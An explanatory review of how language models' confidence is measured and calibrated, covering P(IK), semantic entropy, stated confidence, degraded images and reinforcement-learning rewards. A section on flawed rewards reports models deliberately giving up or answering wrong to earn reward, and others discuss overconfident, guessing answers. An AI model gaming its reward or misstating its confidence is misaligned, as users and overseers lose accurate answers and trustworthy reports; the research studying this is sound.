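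Image classifiers usually become overconfident when their inputs shift, but P(IK) was mostly underconfident on new tasks. One possible reason is that the extra output treats an unfamiliar kind of question as one the model can't answer. Underconfidence is the safer error in a system that passes doubtful questions to a person, but the person would receive many questions that the model could have answered. Developers also can't rely on the error being in that direction, because training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but made P(IK) overconfident there instead of underconfident.

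P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data to predict P(IK). On trivia questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average P(IK) was 46.3% and the second model's was 40.9%. On questions that only the second model answered correctly, the first model's average was 40.8% and the second's was 47.7%. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it answered correctly than on those that only the other did, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

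P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although its training used only bare questions. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. Wrong hints for maths problems also raised it somewhat.

### Measuring agreement between answers

The third approach asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the steps. A model that judges whether one sentence implies another compares the sampled answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The probabilities within each group are then added up, and the entropy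 measures how widely they are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of group c. In the example of the French capital, the two groups have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so the semantic entropy is 0.65. The entropy over the four separate texts is 1.36. If the four replies had named four different cities, the entropy over texts would still be 1.36, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.36, reflecting the model's greater uncertainty.

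Semantic entropy can be low when a model is wrong, because the model may keep repeating a misconception it has learned, and high when every answer is right. For example, a model asked for a composite number below 100 might say 4, 9, 12 and 15 equally often, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.39 with no mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues met this problem in an earlier form of the method, which used the entropy over texts. On programming problems, it became worse at predicting success as models grew, because larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs. Grouping answers by meaning does not solve the problem when correct answers differ in more than wording.

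Entropy is also not a probability, so *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts it to a confidence with a formula that gives 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as the entropy grows. Any such formula ranks the answers in the same order and therefore gives the same AUROC, but the ECE depends on the formula. A simpler measure of confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, which already lies between 0 and 1.

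### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is the simplest substitute. The user prompts the model to add a figure such as "80%" to its answer. This takes a single reply and no access to token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. However, the figure is generated text, and ordinary training does little to make it match the model's chance of being right.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained language models to state in words how confident they were in their arithmetic answers. Kadavath and colleagues tried a similar method for estimating P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer, by having the model reply with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They saw no major gains in early experiments, so they used an extra output on the model to estimate P(IK) instead.

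Interest in verbalized confidence grew after Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for models fine-tuned on human feedback, it could be better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. It could still be badly calibrated, however. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models were overconfident when asked for their confidence in several different ways, with most stated values between 80% and 100%.

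### Recent comparisons

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), a Llama model had a similar ECE with verbalized confidence (17.0%) and P(True) (16.1%). But verbalized confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from mistakes, with an AUROC of 51.0, compared with 67.3 for P(True). This difference does not show in the ECE. Comparing the answer with four alternatives, through a softmax at a temperature of 0.7, cut the ECE of P(True) to 6.5%.

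*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares P(True) with semantic entropy on 12 models that accept images as well as text. It first uses labelled examples to fit a function that turns each method's score into a probability of error. The table gives the average results, with semantic entropy computed from ten samples per question.

| Length of answers | P(True), ECE (%) | P(True), Brier score | Semantic entropy, ECE (%) | Semantic entropy, Brier score |
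|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16.0 | 0.221 | 12.5 | 0.192 |
| One sentence | 10.6 | 0.190 | 15.5 | 0.226 |
| Long | 10.0 | 0.212 | 9.0 | 0.213 |

Neither method is consistently better. For long answers, the lowest ECE came from predicting the same average error rate for every question, which gives no indication of which answers are more likely to be wrong. The paper therefore advises reading the ECE together with the Brier score.

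Methods that compare the meanings of several samples discriminated best, as measured by AUROC, for models of up to 8 billion parameters, while P(True) did best for those with 26 to 72 billion. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models judge their own answers better. On long answers, both approaches had an AUROC of about 74, but P(True) needed two fifths of the computation. The comparison covers only methods that need no training, so it leaves out P(IK).

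The order of the methods can also change from one test to another. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 70 and verbalized confidence had 58. In another, verbalized confidence had 55, semantic entropy 46 and P(True) 37, so the last two ranked answers worse than guessing would. These methods all had ECEs above 50%, which is a strong reason not to read their raw scores as probabilities.

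*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its verbalized confidence is not, or the reverse, so a developer who has tested one knows little about the other. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, changing the prompt doesn't reliably remove overconfidence in the numbers a model states, although combining those numbers with sampling can help.

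### When next-token training calibrates whole answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models' distributions over meanings are usually calibrated, although pretraining scores the models on single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. Semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, that answer should be right for 70% of the questions on which semantic confidence is 0.7.

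Their explanation extends Błasiok and colleagues' argument that training should find any simple correction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower its semantic confidence to 0.6 and its average NLL by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its loss.

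A language model writes one token at a time and never outputs its semantic confidence. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of possible first tokens, such as "Paris", "It's" or "The". "It's" could also begin "It's Rome", so the right change depends on how likely each beginning is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if the model has this information at every step, a small addition to the network can make the correction. They assume that pretraining finds such easy corrections, but have only partial proofs of this.

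This account predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can infer from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. It should therefore be calibrated when it answers a trivia question directly, but often not when it works through a maths problem first, because it usually can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones, whereas calibration improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' tests with lettered options. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

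Base models that reasoned before answering maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different one. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the semantic confidence is only 0.6. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer the maths problems immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the underconfidence.

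They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. The model's calibration tended to be worse when these predictions were worse. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the broad pattern of results, because it measures the knowledge that the mechanism requires. But the test covered only one family of models and one dataset, with three styles of answer.

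Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between language models and overconfident image classifiers to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while image classifiers such as Guo and colleagues' ResNet were often trained past that point.

The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions that invite common misconceptions, since a model that imitates human text may confidently repeat them. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on such questions, but the questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was among the options in the prompt. The main practical drawback of semantic confidence is the computation it takes, because the model must generate many answers to each question.

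### Stated confidence on degraded images

Vision-language models that answer in text raise two problems that researchers have studied separately. Their images can be noisy or blurred, as with image classifiers, and their answers come without class probabilities, as with language models. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked three commercial models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, to answer questions about pictures and state their confidence. They used 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, and added noise, blur or compression to the pictures at five levels of severity.

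On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every level of all three corruptions, and their ECE rose with severity, most clearly for noise. On the hard questions, the ECE rose clearly for blur and compression as well. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With noise added, it reported nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly degraded images, and the researchers left these refusals out of the calculation. GPT-4 Vision refused more often than the others on blurred images, which may partly explain its lower ECE there.

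The study could not compare stated confidence with token probabilities, because these were not available for commercial models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) made that comparison on two small open models, using 100 food photographs and six kinds of degradation. The questions had four options, but the models wrote out their answers. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was 0.87 to 0.90 under every condition. SmolVLM rarely gave a usable number.

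Ferdous reports that Qwen2-VL's average token probability detected its mistakes better than its stated confidence did. On photographs with strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, the AUROC was 91 for token probability and 69 for stated confidence. The gap was wider on 100 clean photographs, at 92 against 49, but that result is less informative because the model made only one mistake, and both figures depend on how that mistake was ranked.

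On very dark photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the average stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and the average token probability by only 6. Ferdous then tried temperature scaling. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean photographs, cut the ECE on those from 9.0% to 0.2% but raised it on the darkest ones from 65.0% to 75.6%. Ferdous attributes this to a nearly constant signal that contains no information to recover. A simpler explanation for the direction of the change, which also applies to the image classifier EVA, is that a temperature below 1 raises confidence on every photograph, including the dark ones, on which the model was already far too confident.

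In other models, token probabilities are not a dependable replacement for stated confidence. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 open questions about undamaged images. Its average token probability was almost always about 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, even with lenient matching to the reference answers.

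A model's stated confidence may also depend little on what it wrote beforehand. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which described an image, reasoned about it and then rated its confidence in each part. When the researchers varied this text, the ratings for the visual part hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. The proportion was higher, at about 70% to 79%, in a version trained to be better calibrated.

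## What does reinforcement learning do to a language model's calibration?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Most chatbots go through this stage after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to the true next token, which tends to keep base models calibrated. Rewards don't include this penalty unless someone adds one, and models trained on the usual rewards tend to become overconfident.

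### Preference training and a single temperature

Reinforcement learning for early chatbots relied mainly on human preferences between answers. In 2023 OpenAI published two plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The probabilities GPT-4 gave the letters A to D closely matched how often each was right before reinforcement learning, but not afterwards.

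Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022 in a model trained on human preferences. They largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations by dividing its logits by a single temperature, T = 2.5.

The repair suggests that preference training had mostly stretched the gaps between logits by a common factor and had kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful. But the test covered only single-letter answers, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the temperature can also correct calibration for free-text answers, stated confidence, or models that reason before they answer.

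Reasoning makes calibration harder, because a model usually settles on its answer while reasoning and then writes it down with a probability near 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this on a model that was right on 63% of questions. The average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 36%. But the AUROC was 72, the highest of the methods they compared on those questions, so a correction fitted on held-out data, which they did not try, might have removed much of the error. On maths problems the AUROC was 52, barely above chance, which leaves a correction almost no information to use.

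### Why a reward for correctness ignores doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, its expected reward is still its chance of being right, whatever number it states, so training doesn't encourage it to state an accurate confidence. The reward also favors guessing over admitting ignorance, because a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets 0.01 on average and "I don't know" gets 0.

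The same reward distorts confidence measured by repeated sampling. Suppose a model's information supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. NLL is lowest if it gives A in 60% of its attempts. If it gives A in a share s of them, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This is highest at s = 1. A fully trained model would always answer A, and the agreement between its answers would suggest certainty.

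In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct text. Their proof supports only a weaker claim, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct texts also earns the full reward. They did find that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 when they trained it on maths problems.

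ECE doesn't always rise with confidence, because accuracy rises too. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, in per cent, before and after training on correctness alone. It includes results from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 53 | 37 |
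| Same models | Six other datasets | 40 | 46 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on maths | Maths | 39 | 26 |
| Same models | Five other datasets | 45 | 49 |
| Ma and colleagues, trained on maths | Maths | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, trained on maths | Maths | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| Same models | Eight other datasets | 46.9 | 51.5 |

After reinforcement learning, ECE fell on the kind of question used in training and rose on other kinds wherever researchers tested them. The fall mostly reflects better accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 37% and an AUROC of 50%. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would get the same results. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after), so better accuracy did little to offset the extra confidence.

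Ma and colleagues also report a measure meant to count only overconfident bins. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, but the ECE reported alongside the 0.362 value is only 0.248, so they must have calculated the measure differently. The rise in average confidence is clearer evidence of training's effect.

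### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q from the usual reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest at q = p, where the second term disappears and leaves p². With p = 0.6, a model that reports 0.6 gets an expected reward of 0.36, and one that reports certainty gets 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The model still gains from finding better answers, since an answer with p = 0.8 raises the maximum expected reward to 0.64.

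The squared error is a proper scoring rule, but not every proper rule works here. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. At p = 0.6, an honest model's expected reward is then 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence near zero gets a higher reward, about 0. The next table shows the expected reward of an honest model under four rules.

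| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness with the logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Squared error alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Only the reward in the first row keeps rising as p, the chance of being right, goes from 0 to 1. In the second row, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward than any answer with p between 0 and 0.5. In the third row, this range extends to about 0.65. In the last row, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward than any other answer that isn't certain to be right.

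### Results of the calibration reward

To test the reward, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so low confidence was often justified. They also tried training a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were right, which takes more compute.

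| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE (%) | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 54 | 53 | 53.3 | 54 | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 50 | 37 | 53.9 | 50 | 46 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0 | 66 | 7 | 53.9 | 58 | 24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 69 | 3 | 56.2 | 68 | 21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Discrimination improved less. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21 on these questions, while a model that stated 62% for every answer would score 0.235. On other datasets the trained model's ECE was 21%, which is half the base model's but still large.

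The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but this affected calibration less than the reward did. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness lowered the ECE from 37% to 34%, while removing it from the model trained with the calibration reward raised the ECE from 3% to 9%.

The researchers also checked whether the model's confidences in rival answers were consistent. Only one answer to a question can be right, so these confidences should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA they added up to about 1, but on other datasets the sum was often higher, which means the model could be confident in two contradictory answers.

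### Models that choose to be wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a badly designed reward really leads models to answer wrongly on purpose. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on a variant of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing and on two sets of maths problems.

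| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness with the logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Squared error alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

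By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 where the reward favored not attempting the question. On the HotpotQA variant, it did this more often on hard questions than on easy ones, as the calculation predicts.

The incentive didn't always change the model's behavior, though. With the doubled penalty, the model kept answering hard BigMath problems even though it got only about a third of them right. A developer could therefore train with a flawed reward on one dataset, see no harm, and then lose all accuracy on another.

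Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithmic penalty by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so that giving up could increase the expected reward only when an answer had less than about a 0.5% chance of being right. With this smaller penalty, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness reward on every dataset.

They also proved a general condition under which a reward favours both honesty and effort, but meeting it did not guarantee good accuracy. A hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties met the condition, yet training with it led to an accuracy of only 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems. Such a proof concerns the best possible outcome of training, which a real training run may not reach.

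Rewards that satisfy the condition can still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence compared with underconfidence. In most of the experiments, which also included Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, lighter penalties for overconfidence produced more overconfident models, so developers can choose a reward based on which error they would rather risk.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a "fundamental gradient conflict". They consider an overconfident model that is somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more frequent, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration is supposed to lower it. The two goals then push the model's weights in opposing directions.

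The conflict depends on the derivation treating accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates the calibration update. Suppose a model states 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, and is right half the time. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If it becomes right 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 0.86 but the gap shrinks to 0.26, so better accuracy has improved calibration. A model can also learn to state lower confidence in the same answer without changing its accuracy.

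Separating the two goals may still make training more stable. In the method that Ma and colleagues propose, DCPO, the reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a second reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the confidence is a mixture:

target = λ · (share of right answers among eight attempts) + (1 − λ) · (1 if this attempt is right, otherwise 0)

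The share of correct answers is a less noisy signal than a single result, and the second term indicates which attempts deserve more confidence.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged the results over five tests. With the correctness reward, accuracy was 60.4%, or 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. Accuracy was 56.5% and ECE was 13.9% with Damani and colleagues' combined reward, compared with 60.8% and 12.8% with DCPO. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 25.8%.

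The combined reward thus appears to lower accuracy by almost four points, but by only about one if both models have to state their confidence. Wang and colleagues found no loss when they trained the same model with the combined reward. Its accuracy on eight maths tests was 65.3%, compared with 64.2% for the correctness reward and 64.7% for DCPO. The loss therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

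DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. As Tan and colleagues point out, this is not a proper score and so can favour exaggeration. With λ = 0.5, a model that is right in 70% of its attempts and can't tell which ones does best by always stating a confidence of about 0.85. DCPO's good results show that this incentive did little harm in practice, but a squared difference would avoid it.

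### Preparing the model to express doubt

A calibration reward can teach a model only about confidence levels that it states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question from three open models and found that the models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers. They proved that the training signal for any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 0.3 in one answer out of a thousand, it has almost no chance to learn that 0.3 would often have received a higher reward.

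A model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward showed this limit. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its overall ECE improved during training, but its AUROC did not. The model had lowered its confidence in general without learning to tell which of its answers were correct.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, for example, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4, the success rate. About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so they selected equal numbers of examples for each target value. The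 model learned confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't imitate mistakes.

They tested this preparation with five reinforcement learning methods. The table gives results for two of them.

| Training | Accuracy, maths (%) | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths (%) | AUROC, other | ECE, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 71.9 | 34.4 | 65.7 | 46.9 |
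| Preparation only | 58.5 | 79.9 | 14.2 | 61.2 | 25.5 |
| Combined reward | 65.3 | 82.4 | 14.5 | 69.4 | 31.2 |
| Preparation, then combined reward | 67.2 | 86.3 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 18.2 |
| DCPO | 64.7 | 78.2 | 12.2 | 68.1 | 32.4 |
| Preparation, then DCPO | 64.8 | 85.1 | 10.4 | 72.8 | 17.3 |

The preparation improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods without lowering average accuracy. On its own, it achieved about the same ECE on maths as the combined reward, but it worsened discrimination on other subjects. Reinforcement learning then raised discrimination on those subjects above its original level.

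Supervised preparation can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues had earlier tried it with just 500 examples. This lowered the ECE on maths from 10% to 8%, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspected that the model had forgotten some of its earlier abilities. The newer method avoided that loss, perhaps because its examples came from the model's own answers, while the earlier ones included analyses by another model.

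### Do tests reward guessing?

These experiments change the reward during training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare finished models need to change as well. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a base model's probabilities fit its training text after pretraining, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match its training text.

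When a benchmark grades answers only as right or wrong, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want to lead the rankings therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering pays if

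p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which holds exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 0.75 and loses 1 point at t = 0.9.

This proposal is closely related to the calibration reward. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the quiz over all thresholds, with suitable weights, produces rewards that favour both honesty and effort. With weights of 2(1 − t), a right answer given with confidence c earns

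∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one loses ∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = c². That is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. The training experiments support the argument for models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. GPT-4 and Kadavath and colleagues' model lost calibration after training that involved human preferences, so their loss may have other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but adds that preference training can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Changing how benchmarks grade "I don't know" would not fix that problem.

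That paper also says that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading only amplifies it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. These positions are closer than they look, since some questions will always exceed what a model knows, but the model can decline to answer them instead of answering falsely. Whether abstaining is better depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

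In practice, a model can follow a confidence target only if it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. After Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness, its stated confidence distinguished the two no better than chance, so telling it to answer only when more than 75% confident would have achieved little. New grading rules would not give a model this ability, though they would give developers a reason to train for it.

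Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and that it suits single factual questions better than long texts such as biographies, which can contain several errors. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a search may fail to find an answer. The team's peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the central claim that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

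### Frontier models

Public scores for the largest commercial models often measure something close to calibration, but not calibration itself. For example, the website Live in the Future reports how GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, performed on a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on that test at the time. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it answered nearly nine in ten wrongly instead of abstaining, a share called the "hallucination rate".

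GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 38% of the questions and abstained on about 5%, so roughly 60% of the answers it gave were right. It rarely declined to answer, which fits the argument about guessing. But the rate doesn't measure how confident the model was in its wrong answers. It would have been the same if the model had marked each of them as 30% likely to be right. The website calls the outcome "structurally inevitable", which goes further than Kalai and colleagues, who say that models can learn to abstain.

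Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, comes closer to measuring calibration. Models are asked to state their confidence, and the published results include calibration error as well as accuracy. However, calibration error can fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer, an increase in accuracy from 10% to 50% halves its calibration error, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

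Calibration rewards have mostly been tested on small models. None of the calibration-reward experiments described here used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on a commercial model.
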